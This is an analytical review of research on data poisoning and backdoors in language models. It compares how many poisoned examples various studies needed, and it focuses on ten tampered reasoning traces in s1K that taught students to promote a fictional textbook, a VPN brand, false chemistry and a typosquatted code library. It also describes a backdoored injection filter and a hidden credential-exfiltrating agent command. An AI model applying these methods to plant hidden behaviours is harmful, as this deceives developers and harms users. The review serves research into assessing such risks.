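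The number 250 is therefore specific to one easy behaviour, measured straight after pretraining. Other fine-tuning work also found steep thresholds, but at very different counts. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), the success rate rose from 31% with 15 poisoned examples to 94% with 24, while in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) the jump came between 640 and 832. For a given behaviour and training method, the number of poisoned examples needed seems to stay roughly constant as the amount of clean data changes. For the same reason, Matsuoka doesn't assume in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) that success rates carry over from one experiment to another.

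Surprisingly, clean data can make poison stronger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a teacher model to answer in German and had it continue lists of numbers in response to prompts containing a particular name. The lists contained no German, but a student can sometimes pick up a teacher's habits from data that looks unrelated. A student trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean lists, written for prompts without the name, the student answered in German 72% of the time when the name appeared and never when it didn't.

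The difference was not due to more training. When the student trained on only the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as the full mixture took, it still never answered in German. With 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, the rate of German answers was at most 4%.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the student can't tell what the hidden habit belongs to when the name and the number task always occur together. Clean examples of the same task without the name settle the matter. Their simplified model of this gives the strength of the backdoor, on a scale from 0 to 1, as

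$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)},$$

where n_p is the number of poisoned examples, n_c the number of clean ones, and q how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c describe how strongly the student resists linking the habit to the task and to the name. With their illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of 0.03, and adding 100,000 closely matching clean ones raises it to 0.76. However much clean data there is, L stays below 1/(1 + c/n_p), so the poison count still sets the ceiling.

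In the experiments, the poison also needed a minimum number of examples to work. With 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned ones had no effect, 500 gave 18% and 1,500 gave 70%. Another of their experiments used 970 examples, about the size of s1K. The poisoned examples had a prompt asking the model to exploit the way a task is graded, and answers that did so. When all 970 examples were poisoned, the student gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under that prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. When only a fifth were poisoned, it gave misaligned answers to 15.7%.

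In the Llama experiment, Souly and colleagues always included one refused request for every poisoned one, so the contrast between trigger and no trigger was present at every dataset size. They varied mostly the amount of unrelated data. Whether the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant may depend on having enough of that contrast. A reasoning dataset would provide it automatically if the trigger appeared in only a few of its thousand questions.

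The two groups' results on batches conflict. Clarke and colleagues found that 500 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones had no effect with batches of 64 or fewer, which contain less than one poisoned list on average. Adding clean data also weakened the attack once the average fell below one. But GPT-3.5-turbo learned its backdoor with a batch size of one and fewer than 100 poisoned examples in 100,000. This is probably because its training examples showed the German answers openly, whereas the number lists contained only a faint sign of the habit. Most tampered reasoning traces would presumably be more like the German examples.

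The share does seem to matter when an attacker just wants to make a model worse. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a fraction ε of the pretraining text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage roughly followed a power law, C·ε^a, where the exponent a varied with model size and training time. A plausible reason for the contrast with backdoors is that corrupted and clean text affect the same predictions, so adding clean text reduces the damage. A rare trigger occurs only in the poisoned examples, so clean examples do little to correct what the model learns about it.

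For a selective attack without a trigger, both the number and the share of poisoned examples probably matter. If an attacker wants a false claim to appear whenever a topic comes up, accurate examples on that topic counteract the poisoned ones, so the poisoned share of that topic's examples could matter more than the poisoned share of the whole dataset. Souly and colleagues tested only backdoors, so their result doesn't settle this case.

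### No discount for a small set

If a backdoor takes 50 poisoned examples, an attacker needs about 50 whether the dataset has 1,000 examples or 100,000. The fitted formulas lower that number by only three to five for a set a hundred times smaller. The idea that small sets need far fewer comes from applying a large set's percentage to a small one. Fifty examples are 0.05% of 100,000, but 0.05% of s1K is half an example, and nothing in these experiments suggests that so little would work. The attacker is worse off with a small set in one respect, because 50 tampered traces would make up one in every twenty examples in s1K.

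If small reasoning sets are attractive targets, it must be for other reasons. One is reuse, since a tampered trace in a popular set reaches every model trained on it. Another is trust, if developers download a well-known set without reading it. Anthropic makes a related point about pretraining, where it says getting any data into the training set is a bigger obstacle for attackers than the exact number of documents.

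Repetition is a third reason. The fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues made one pass over the data, so 50 poisoned examples meant 50 exposures. Ten tampered traces also give 50 exposures in five passes over s1K, and four give 60 in 15 passes over LIMO. This comparison assumes that a model learns as much from seeing an example again as from seeing a new one. Clarke and colleagues found some evidence for this. One pass over 50,000 poisoned and a million clean lists gave a success rate of 84%, and ten passes over a tenth of the data gave 72% and 77% in two sets of runs.

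The estimate could still be too low. The s1 training used a peak learning rate of 10⁻⁵, a fifth of the rate in the Llama experiments, and attacks need more poison at lower rates. The attacker's advantage comes from the number of passes, not the size of the set, so five passes over 100,000 examples would help just as much. Developers repeat small sets more often because doing so takes little compute and, as Kopiczko and colleagues found, works well.

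The last source of leverage is that a backdoor can survive when the poisoned dataset is mixed into a larger one. If a developer combines s1K with 99,000 other examples, 50 tampered traces fall from 5% of the data to 0.05%, but the evidence from Llama and GPT-3.5-turbo suggests the backdoor should still work. Clean reasoning examples of the same kind might also strengthen a weak backdoor. However, the developer may train on 100,000 examples only once. An attacker who relied on ten tampered traces repeated five times would then get ten exposures instead of 50, fewer than any count that produced 80% success in the GPT-3.5-turbo experiments.

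## What decides how many poisoned examples are needed?

The number of poisoned examples an attack needs can stay constant as clean data grows, but that constant differs widely between experiments. The German backdoor that Souly and colleagues put into GPT-3.5-turbo took 50 to 90 examples, while in fine-tuning experiments from 2026 the number ranged from 15 to 750 or more. The behavior the attacker wants seems to explain most of this gap, but the model, the training recipe and luck also matter.

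### Two dozen examples to change one word

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Travis Lelle poisoned the kind of filter that developers put in front of a chatbot. The filter reads a user's message and answers with one word, classifying the message as harmless or as an attempt to override the chatbot's instructions. The backdoor made it classify any such attempt as harmless if the message began with a trigger phrase. Lelle kept all 546 clean training examples and added the poisoned ones to them.

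A filter based on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model let through one attack in 60 when trained with ten poisoned examples, the same as when trained with none. Lelle then trained three filters at each count from 15 to 24. The attacks' average success rate was 31% with 15 poisoned examples, 46% with 18, 73% with 20 and 94% with 24. Accuracy on ordinary messages stayed around 95%, so a developer who checked only that would not have noticed the poisoning.

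In the middle of this range, the result depended heavily on the random seed. Success averaged 79% with 21 poisoned examples and 69% with 22. Lelle attributes this to some messages making better poison than others. But the seed that selected the messages also set the starting weights and the order of the training data, so we can't tell from this experiment which of the three was responsible. If the order matters, the same poisoned dataset could produce a working backdoor in one developer's model and have almost no effect on another's.

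A 7-billion-parameter model from the same family needed fewer poisoned examples. With five, the success rate averaged 26% across three runs, which reached 3%, 15% and 58%. The paper's summary reports the best run's 58%. The average rose to 66% with seven examples, 85% with ten and 96% with 15.

Lelle trained the filters as LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that training adjusts while the original model stays frozen. For a weight matrix W, the adapter learns two thin matrices B and A, and the model uses W + BA instead. The rank is the number of columns in B, and it limits how complicated the change can be. With 25 poisoned examples, the backdoor's success rate averaged 53% at rank 8 and reached 100% at ranks 16 and 32, although the rank-16 figure comes from a single run. Accuracy on ordinary messages was about the same at all three ranks, so the low rank weakened the backdoor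 without making the filter worse at its intended task. This offers little protection for s1K, because its usual recipe updates all the model's weights.

The wording of the trigger also made a difference. Lelle's main trigger was a short citation of a technical standard, including an abbreviation that is rare in ordinary text. A phrase about twice as long, made mostly of common words, reached only 79% with 25 examples. The two triggers differed in length, rarity and meaning, so the reason isn't clear. Models also differ in which part of a trigger they learn. The Qwen filter reacted mainly to the rare abbreviation, but a small Llama model trained on the same data reacted to the citation's common first word. As a result, the Llama model's backdoor went off on many unrelated phrases, which would make it easier to discover by accident.

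### At least 750 for a hidden action

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, tried to teach a much more demanding behaviour to an agent that carries out software tasks by issuing commands. Once the date in its instructions reached a chosen year, the agent was supposed to issue both the command the user needed and a second one that sent the user's credentials to the attacker. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 161 times, with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones, and counted the behaviour as learned if the agent issued the extra command on at least 90% of requests with the trigger.

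No model learned it from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when nearly half the training data was poisoned. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples, but here too the outcome could depend on the seed. Four runs with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples had success rates of 99.7%, 99.6%, 88.6% and 23.1%. Their final training losses were almost identical, so a developer could not have used the loss to tell these models apart.

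Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters and their share of the dataset does not. The floor at 750 is good evidence that the number matters. They argue that the share doesn't because success didn't rise steadily with it. When they grouped the runs by share, 22 of 48 succeeded at 25–35% and only 6 of 17 at 35–45%. That dip is small enough to be chance, and over the whole range success rose from 0 of 18 runs at shares below 15% to 21 of 24 at shares above 55%. Runs with a higher share also tended to have more poisoned examples, so grouping by share can't separate the two effects.

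The amount of clean data had a clearer effect on whether the behaviour stayed hidden. In the table, a model's behaviour counts as hidden if the extra command appeared on at most 2% of requests without the trigger.

| Clean examples | Models that learned the behaviour | Models that also hid it | Median rate without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 795 | 11 | 0 | 94% |
| 1,193 | 10 | 1 | 86% |
| 1,591 | 7 | 3 | 13% |
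| 1,988 | 7 | 6 | 0.5% |
| 2,386 | 5 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 3,181 | 23 | 23 | 0.3% |

The clean examples show the model when not to act, and with too few of them it acts almost all the time. Pallakonda and colleagues put the boundary at equal numbers of poisoned and clean examples. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 models hid the behaviour, compared with 7 of 27 when they did. The rule is rough, because the first group includes all 23 models with the largest clean set, and without them its figure drops to 8 of 13.

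### Would s1K be too small?

An attacker hiding this behaviour in a set of 1,000 examples would have to poison at least 750 to teach it, but no more than 500 to keep it tied to the trigger. The smallest set that could meet both conditions has 1,500 examples, half of them poisoned. If these figures carried over, s1K would be too small to hide such a behaviour.

They may not, for several reasons. The usual s1K student has 32 billion parameters, eight times as many as this agent, and larger models tend to need less poison. The task was also hard in ways that another attack could avoid. The trigger was one of many years in the training data, and the model had to reproduce a long command exactly. An attack with a rare trigger phrase and a simpler response might need far fewer examples, as in Lelle's filter. Finally, the 90% threshold is strict. A run at 88.6% counted as a failure, but an attacker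 might be satisfied with much less.

The number of passes over the training data may matter most. Pallakonda and colleagues trained for two passes, so 750 poisoned examples meant 1,500 exposures. Five passes over s1K would give the same number with 300 poisoned examples, and 15 passes over the revised LIMO would with 100. Both counts are well under half of their datasets, so either dataset could hold enough poison if total exposures are what matters. However, an attacker who controls 300 of s1K's 1,000 examples would have nearly as much control over the dataset as its creators.

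### Comparing studies by exposures

Exposures also explain when the share of poison should matter. If training takes S steps with b examples in each, and k of the n examples in the dataset are poisoned, the number of exposures is

$$E = k \cdot \frac{S\,b}{n} = \frac{k}{n} \cdot S\,b .$$

The fraction Sb/n is the number of passes. If a developer always makes the same number of passes, E depends only on the count k, so adding clean data doesn't change it. Souly and colleagues kept passes fixed in their fine-tuning experiments, making one pass at every dataset size. If a developer instead fixes the number of steps, E depends on the share k/n, and adding clean data dilutes the poison. If someone mixed ten tampered traces into 100,000 examples and still trained for s1K's usual 315 steps of 16, the traces would get a total of about half an exposure instead of 50, so most of them would never be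 used in training.

Lelle's filters trained for 200 steps of 16 examples, or about 5.6 passes, so the 24 poisoned examples that gave 94% success amounted to about 135 exposures. This backdoor used fewer poisoned examples than the German one in GPT-3.5-turbo, which took 50 to 90, but more exposures, because GPT-3.5-turbo trained for only one pass.

The gap between the filter and the agent also narrows when measured in exposures, from 50-fold to about 17-fold. The 7-billion-parameter filter was reliable with 15 examples, or about 86 exposures, while the agent needed at least 750 examples, or 1,500 exposures. Both experiments used LoRA adapters on Qwen models with the same peak learning rate, and the agent's adapter had the higher rank. Model size can't account for a gap this wide either, unless the difference between 4 and 7 billion parameters matters far more than other results suggest. Most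 of the remaining gap is probably due to the behaviour and its trigger.

Some older evidence suggests that the number of passes over the training data matters. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes an attack with 100 poisoned examples on models of up to 11 billion parameters. In the 3- and 11-billion-parameter models, most of the attack's effect came after three to six passes, or 300 to 600 exposures to poisoned examples. The paper suggests stopping training early as a defence. With a small reasoning set, this would make training less effective, since Kopiczko and colleagues found that many passes are a large part of what makes such sets work.

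Exposures are still a crude measure. None of the sweeps by Lelle, Souly et al. or Pallakonda et al. held the poison count fixed and varied only the number of passes. Exposures also differ in size, from a single changed word, as in Lelle's filter, to a trace of several thousand tokens.

### Larger models usually need less

The 2023 experiments gave an early sign that larger models are more vulnerable to poisoning. With the same 100 poisoned examples, a 3-billion-parameter model misclassified more than twice as many texts as a 770-million-parameter model. But in another attack, meant to worsen the models' general performance, the 11-billion-parameter model was the least affected.

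Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, tested this more systematically on 24 models from eight families, with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, 25 to 100 of them poisoned, and each model made five passes, so it saw poisoned examples 125 to 500 times. One set taught compliance with harmful requests and another taught hostility towards a particular politician. Larger models learned both behaviours more readily. A third set contained a backdoor that made the model write insecure code once the stated year changed, and there the evidence for a size effect was only suggestive. One family, Gemma 2, probably showed the reverse trend, and nobody has explained why.

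The political case had no trigger. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o all acquired a significant bias from at most 100 poisoned examples in 5,000. The clean data consisted of passages from books, which presumably contained little or nothing about the politician to counteract the poison. A mathematics dataset like LIMO would contain equally little to counteract a slanted claim about politics.

Results from pretraining are consistent with this. Hu and colleagues trained models of three sizes on the same 100-billion-token corpus with 0.1% of it poisoned, so only the size differed. With a trigger that occurs naturally in file paths, the finished agents issued the attacker's command on 13% of test prompts at 0.6 billion parameters, 52% at 1.7 billion and 93% at 4 billion. These are averages over three seeds, and results for the 1.7-billion-parameter model ranged from 24% to 84%. Size made little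 difference in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, but the behaviour they tested was much easier to learn, and perhaps even their smallest model could learn it from a few hundred documents.

None of this evidence covers the usual s1K student, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on a thousand reasoning traces. But it doesn't suggest that the student's size would protect it, and an estimate of the number of poisoned examples needed is more likely to be too high than too low if it is based on a small model.

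### The same kind of behaviour at two stages of training

With few poisoned documents, Hu and colleagues' agents hardly learned to issue the command, even by a measure that allowed 32 attempts per prompt. The best agent trained with 2,500 poisoned documents issued it in about 0.07% of individual attempts, and the best trained with 50,000 did so in 2.2%.

*SilentCall* needed about a thousand poisoned examples, while the pretraining attack needed roughly half a million documents, even though both used 4-billion-parameter models with the Qwen3 design and aimed to make an agent run a malicious command. The triggers and measures differed, but the stage of training is probably the main reason for the gap. Poison in pretraining has to survive clean post-training, whereas the poison in *SilentCall* was part of the fine-tuning data and already had the format of the agent's real conversations. A tampered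 trace in s1K is like the poison in *SilentCall*, at least if nobody trains the student further. The large numbers needed in pretraining are therefore not evidence that small reasoning sets are safe.

Hu and colleagues also found that the form of the poison can matter more than the amount. Some of their documents were sample conversations in which an agent met the trigger and issued the command. Others stated in ordinary prose that the trigger leads to the command. With the file-path trigger and the same 0.1% share, the 4-billion-parameter agents reached 3% after training on the conversations and 93% on the prose. They suggest that a conversation teaches a response that later training easily overwrites, while a statement teaches something more like a belief, which the agent can apply in formats it has never seen.

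### Could traces teach more per example than answers?

An example with only a question and an answer, and no reasoning trace, shows the student model what to do in one situation. If the attacker wants a simple response to a fixed trigger, a few dozen of these may be enough. A broader behaviour, such as favouring one company whenever its interests are at stake, is harder to teach because it has to carry over to situations the attacker didn't foresee. The attacker would need examples from many different areas.

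A tampered trace could instead spell out the steps of noting that the company has something to gain, comparing the options and choosing the one that helps the company. A student that learned this way of thinking might use it on new questions, as it does with habits such as checking a result. A handful of varied traces might then achieve what would otherwise take hundreds of answers. Supervised fine-tuning suits this attack because it can train the student on thoughts the student would never have produced by itself.

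The evidence for this is indirect. Ren and colleagues found that habits of reasoning carry over from an arithmetic game to other subjects, and that traces change a model's answers to harmful requests more than bare solutions do. Yong and Bach's 50 safety examples also taught through reasoning. Hu and colleagues' prose documents also fit the argument, though they were not traces and numbered about half a million.

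However, the careful human solutions collected by Du and colleagues taught a student very little, so a student doesn't automatically learn good thinking from a trace that shows it. A student might also copy the wording of a tampered trace without applying the idea anywhere new. Settling this would require teaching the same behaviour with traces and with answers alone, at equal poison counts, and testing both students on unfamiliar subjects. None of the studies described so far did this. This kind of attack is also easy to spot, because anyone who reads the traces, in the dataset or in the student's own output, will see open reasoning about serving a company.

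### The experiments side by side

The table includes Yong and Bach's safety examples, which were not poison but were used in the conditions closest to those of a small reasoning set. Ten tampered traces in s1K, the number in the next section's experiment, would give 50 exposures. That is at the low end of what has worked for even the simplest behaviours.

| Study | Behaviour | Model | Poison count | Share | Passes | Exposures | Success |
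|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Answering in German after a trigger | GPT-3.5-turbo | 50–90 | 0.05–9% | 1 | 50–90 | 80% |
| Lelle | One-word misclassification after a trigger | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 24 | 4.2% | 5.6 | about 135 | 94% |
| Lelle | The same | Qwen2.5, 7B | 15 | 2.7% | 5.7 | about 86 | 96% |
| Yong and Bach | Refusing harmful requests, no trigger | 7B student of s1K-1.1 | 50 | 4.8% | 5 | 250 | over 95% |
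| Pallakonda and colleagues | Hidden extra command after a date | Qwen3, 4B | under 750 | up to 49% | 2 | under 1,500 | no run reached 90% |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | The same | Qwen3, 4B | 3,181 | 50% | 2 | 6,362 | 99.6% |
| Hu and colleagues | Malicious command after a rare string, planted in pretraining | Qwen3 design, 4B | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1 | 2,500 | 1.4% (any of 32 attempts) |
| Hu and colleagues | Malicious command after a file path, planted in pretraining | Qwen3 design, 4B | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 1 | about 500,000 | 93% (any of 32 attempts) |

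## What happened when ten traces in s1K were altered?

In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) altered ten of the 1,000 reasoning traces in s1K and trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the modified dataset. When they asked the model what to read on organic chemistry, 79% of its answers recommended a textbook that doesn't exist. The ten altered examples were chemistry problems that didn't ask for a book, and they kept their original final answers.

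The group came mainly from Northeastern University, Cambridge, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. They say earlier attacks on reasoning models had high success rates only when they combined a trigger in the question, bad reasoning in the trace and a wrong final answer, so checking the answers could expose them. In *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated*, Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) kept the answers clean and used a topic as the trigger, but reached success rates of only 5–15%.

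### Ten chemistry problems

An example in s1K consists of a question q, a trace c and an answer r. For ten examples, the attacker swaps c for an altered version c* and leaves the rest alone, which gives the training set

$$D = \{(q_i, c_i^{*}, r_i)\}_{i=1}^{10} \;\cup\; \{(q_j, c_j, r_j)\}_{j=11}^{1000} .$$

The student learns the chemistry along with whatever c* adds. One of the questions asks whether an iodide, a bromide or a chloride would work best in a particular reaction. The altered trace contains the chemical reasoning, with some of the ideas attributed to the fictional textbook, and ends with the same answer as the original, the iodide. Chaudhari and colleagues describe the final answers as correct, but many of s1K's answers are wrong, so a few of the ten may have been wrong from the start. For the attack, it matters only that the alterations didn't change the answers.

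The group tried two ways of adding the content. The first appended a second train of thought to the original trace, which made the trace longer and changed the subject abruptly. The second used a language model to rewrite the trace so that the addition fit in with the chemistry. Rewriting worked at least as well and was harder to detect, so the group used it for the remaining experiments.

Chaudhari and colleagues present this as an attack on tasks that the training set never contains. The training set has no questions on the attacker's topic, but the tampered traces do include reasoning about it, whether the topic is textbooks or online privacy. In the appended version, a chemistry example contains a long piece of reasoning about a privacy question. No example showed the student how to respond when a user asks about the topic directly, or how to carry the recommendation from its trace into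 its final answer, but it did both.

### Five behaviours

The students trained with the s1 recipe, but for three passes instead of five, so the ten tampered traces gave 30 exposures. That is fewer than any successful poison had in the experiments described so far. Each exposure was long, though, and the textbook is named three times in even a short excerpt of the rewritten trace that the group prints.

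For each behaviour, the group asked 100 questions on the attacker's topic and counted the responses that showed the behaviour. The untrained model never showed any of the four behaviours taught through s1K. The table gives the results for the rewritten traces. Its last column shows how far the true rate could plausibly be from the measured rate, given only 100 questions.

| Behaviour | Tampered traces | Success rate | 95% range |
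|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending a fictional chemistry textbook | 10 of 1,000 | 79.0% | 70–86% |
| Misapplying a chemical concept | 10 of 1,000 | 43.0% | 34–53% |
| Promoting a VPN brand in privacy advice | 10 of 1,000 | 69.0% | 59–77% |
| Overstating the anonymity a VPN gives | 10 of 1,000 | 22.0% | 15–31% |
| Importing a wrongly named code library | 200 of 20,000 | 98% | 93–99% |

With appended traces, the textbook reached 78.7%, almost the same as with rewritten traces, but the chemical concept reached only 34.3%. The group sums up its attack as succeeding over 70% of the time, but that is true of only two of the five behaviours, the textbook and the code library.

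The chemical concept was aromaticity, a special stability of certain ring-shaped molecules. According to the tampered traces, only benzene and similar structures have it. When asked about the cyclopentadienyl anion, a five-membered ring that is a standard example of an aromatic ion, the student answered that it is not aromatic and gave the false rule as its reason. The group's other printed example is weaker evidence, because the student correctly answered that cyclooctatetraene is not aromatic and only its reason was wrong. If the group counted answers like this as successes, the rate of wrong verdicts was below 43%. The group doesn't explain how it judged them. Searching the text would be enough to find a book title or a brand name, but deciding whether an answer contains a false idea takes judgement.

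A VPN (virtual private network) encrypts a user's internet traffic and hides its origin. In one test, a therapist moving to online sessions asked how to protect clients' confidentiality, and the student recommended the attacker's VPN brand. The false claim was that a VPN makes its user completely anonymous, although cookies and other tracking methods still work. Here the tampered traces were still chemistry problems, and the student had to apply their content in a field with no obvious connection to them.

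The code experiment used 20,000 programming examples from OpenThoughts. Chaudhari and colleagues altered 200 of them, chosen at random from those that didn't involve web scraping (using programs to collect data from websites). When they asked the student for a web scraper, 98% of the time it imported a library whose name was one character off from a real one. An attacker who published malicious software under that name could get it onto the computers of people who ran the code. The researchers attribute the high rate to the altered pattern being short, distinctive and set in very predictable text, and to the altered traces being spread over many kinds of programming task.

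All four s1K results used ten altered traces, so the differences between them suggest how hard each behaviour is to teach. The student added a name in 69–79% of answers and asserted something false in 22–43%. Chaudhari and colleagues think that the false ideas had to compete with correct information from pretraining. The student's pretraining had covered aromaticity well, but included nothing about the book that could conflict with the altered traces. In *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) ask whether more sophisticated behaviours always need more poison, and point out that nobody can yet measure sophistication or the amount of poison well enough to tell. The four results fit the idea that they do, but don't show whether 50 traces would have closed the gap.

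### How solid are the percentages?

The textbook and aromaticity figures are averages over three training runs, with standard deviations of about one to two points. The group gives a single figure for each of the other behaviours. In the experiments by Lelle and by Pallakonda and colleagues, success varied widely between runs when the poison count was near the minimum. The steady results here suggest that ten traces are well above that minimum for the textbook. The aromaticity success rate was much lower but just as steady, so its failures probably depend on which question the user asks rather than on chance variation in training. The three runs probably used the same ten traces, in which case they don't measure how much the choice of traces matters.

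The group concludes that moving from chemistry to privacy lowered the advertising success rate by only ten points. But the two advertisements differ in more than topic, since one is for an invented book and the other for a well-known company. With 100 questions each, the ten-point gap could also be partly chance.

The group tested for spillover by asking the chemistry students 100 questions on other subjects, such as physics and mathematics, and the attacker's behaviour never appeared. Zero out of 100 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The group reports no such test for the VPN and code experiments. It would have been especially interesting for the VPN, because the ten traces show thinking about a VPN in the middle of a chemistry problem. If the student did the same, anyone who read its traces on chemistry questions could notice, even if the final answers looked normal.

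All the students were Qwen2.5 models. The attack is meant to work for someone who doesn't know which model a victim will train or with what settings, and a test on one model family with one training recipe only partly supports that.

### Fewer traces, more passes, smaller models

The group also varied the share of poisoned traces in s1K. The success rate rose from 0% with clean data to over 80% with 20 tampered traces. The paper doesn't name the behaviour tested here, but the high rate suggests it was the textbook recommendation, which had reached 79% with ten traces. If so, nearly all of the rise came from the first ten.

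Another experiment varied the number of training passes while keeping the same ten traces, which none of the sweeps in the previous section did. Attack success rose sharply and levelled off after three or four passes, or 30 to 40 exposures. This supports the idea that repetition can make up for a low poison count. The result is harder to interpret if all the measurements came from a single run, because the learning rate in the s1 recipe falls towards zero and the last passes would change the student little anyway. Benchmark scores rose and levelled off at about the same time as attack success, so stopping training early would reduce both.

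When Chaudhari and colleagues trained students with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on the same poisoned set, the attack again succeeded more often on larger models. After training, the two smaller models did worse on benchmarks than before, while the two larger ones did better. Yet in a related experiment, a 3-billion-parameter student still showed the attacker's behaviour in 60% of answers, so a model can be too small to benefit from s1K and still learn that behaviour. The group did not test a 32-billion-parameter model, the usual size for s1K.

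Allowing the student a longer trace didn't help either. The group tried various token limits at test time, and the advertising stayed at about 80% at every limit. The aromaticity error became 12% less common as the limit rose from 512 to 2,048 tokens, then became more common again at 4,096 and above. Chaudhari and colleagues take this to mean that the student first corrects itself and then, with more tokens, returns to the error. That is possible, but on 100 questions a dip of this size could easily be chance.

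### Does later training remove it?

Developers often train a model further after a first round on reasoning data. Chaudhari and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter student for three more passes on a clean set of the same size, drawn from OpenThoughts, and its success rate went from 81% to 80%.

This is quite different from the Llama experiments by Souly and colleagues, where training on clean examples after the poison mostly erased the backdoor. The reason isn't clear, but a thousand clean reasoning examples is fairly little training, and probably few or none of them concerned the attacker's topic.

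In a second version, the group combined the new data with the original poisoned set, and the rate rose slightly to 83%. This doesn't show whether the behaviour persists, because the student trained on the ten tampered traces three more times.

They also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two responses. They used 10,000 pairs of correct and incorrect mathematical reasoning, and chose a 3-billion-parameter student to save computation.

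| | Attack success | GPQA | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned student | 60.0% | 32.0% | 63.8% |
| After one pass of DPO | 56.0% | 31.3% | 61.8% |
| After two passes of DPO | 51.0% | 30.3% | 51.2% |

The student's performance in mathematics fell more than the attack's success rate did, so this is a poor remedy. The group suggests that the new data conflicted with the reasoning the student had learned from s1K and made it unlearn good and bad habits together. They recommend preference data aimed at the unwanted behaviour. That seems sensible, but a developer would first have to know what the behaviour is. The fall from 60% to 51% is also small enough to be due to chance.

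### Better scores despite the poison

The poisoned students did better on benchmarks than the model they started from. Training on the set with the VPN advertisement raised the score from 78.0% to 88.2% on MATH500, from 39.4% to 51.0% on GPQA, and from 20.0% to 33.3% on AIME 2024. Chaudhari and colleagues call this a dangerous incentive, because a developer would see the improvement and adopt the poisoned set.

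The benchmark gains are measured against a model with no reasoning training, so they reflect the effect of training on s1K. The other 990 traces were clean, and a developer would see much the same improvement from the original set. The experiment that varied the share of poisoned traces gives a fairer comparison, and its benchmark scores stayed stable as that share increased. The poison therefore did no visible harm to general ability, but there is no sign that it helped. An attacker doesn't need the poison to improve scores, because the original s1K already gives developers a reason to download the dataset.

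The group reports improvements of 10–15% on all three benchmarks for both VPN attacks, but the student that learned the false claim gained only 6 points on GPQA. That student scored 5.5 points below the one that learned the advertisement, although both trained on the same 990 clean traces. The gap is 11 questions out of 198 and is probably mostly noise. The gain on AIME, from 20.0% to 33.3%, is four more problems solved out of 30.

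### Did the student learn to think differently?

A forum post, *reasoning traces as a path to data efficient generalization*, proposes ways to tell whether a student has learned a way of thinking from tampered traces or only copies them. One is to check whether the student avoids mentioning the product when a mention would work against the attacker's goal, since a student that only copies would mention it anyway.

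Chaudhari and colleagues counted only whether the content appeared, so their success rates don't show whether the student copied it or reasoned from it. One of their printed answers looks more like copying. A user whose employer monitors all network traffic asked which privacy tools to use, and the student named the brand as an example of a VPN that the employer might provide, which does nothing about the monitoring. The aromaticity answers are better evidence of reasoning, because the student stated the false rule and then used it to draw a conclusion about a particular molecule.

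The experiment also doesn't show whether traces teach more per example than plain answers. A student trained on ten privacy questions with ordinary answers that recommend the brand might have learned the advertisement just as well. The advantage of tampering with the traces in this experiment is that the final answers show no sign of it.

### Ten traces, or one per cent?

The s1K and OpenThoughts experiments both used a poison share of 1%. The OpenThoughts experiment had 20 times as many tampered traces, but it also targeted a different behaviour and used a different kind of data, so its higher success rate could have several causes. Varying the share within s1K also changed the number of tampered traces, so the study can't separate the effects of number and share. Ten traces might be enough in a set of any size, as the near-constant counts for backdoors would suggest, or a set of 20,000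 might need 200.

The backdoor result may not apply here, because this attack has no trigger. *Phantom Transfer* (2026), the paper behind the post by Draganov and colleagues, describes another attack without a trigger. The attacker instructs a teacher model to admire something, such as the United Kingdom or Catholicism, and has it answer ordinary requests. The attacker then removes every answer that mentions the admired subject, but students trained on the rest still pick up the admiration. In training sets of 5,000 and 10,000 examples, success depended on the share of poisoned examples, not their number. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean.

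A reader of the post attributed the difference to the trigger, arguing that clean examples counteract a broad change in behaviour but don't contain a rare trigger. Research that Clarke and colleagues review only partly fits this explanation. In one study, a student model hardly picked up its teacher's hidden trait when a quarter of its data came from an unbiased teacher, which fits the explanation. But in another, a backdoor meant to work on any request failed when less than about 5% of the preference data was poisoned, even though it had a trigger.

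*Thought-Transfer* falls between these cases. It has no trigger word, but its behaviours belong to narrow topics that s1K by design has no questions on, so the clean traces do little to counteract them. If the reader's explanation is right, mixing the poisoned s1K with 99,000 more mathematics problems would barely weaken the VPN advertisement, as long as the developer made the same number of passes over the data. General chat data could weaken it considerably, because it would include honest privacy advice.

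*Phantom Transfer* also suggests why traces are a convenient place for such content. Poisoned answers to open-ended requests, such as writing a story, worked much better than poisoned answers to questions with few reasonable replies. Most s1K questions have a single right answer, but their traces run to thousands of tokens and can digress.

A direct test would add the same ten tampered traces to clean reasoning sets of 1,000 and 20,000 examples, train for the same number of passes on each, and then repeat the larger run with 200 tampered traces. No published study seems to have run this test on reasoning traces, and no independent group seems to have repeated the original experiment.

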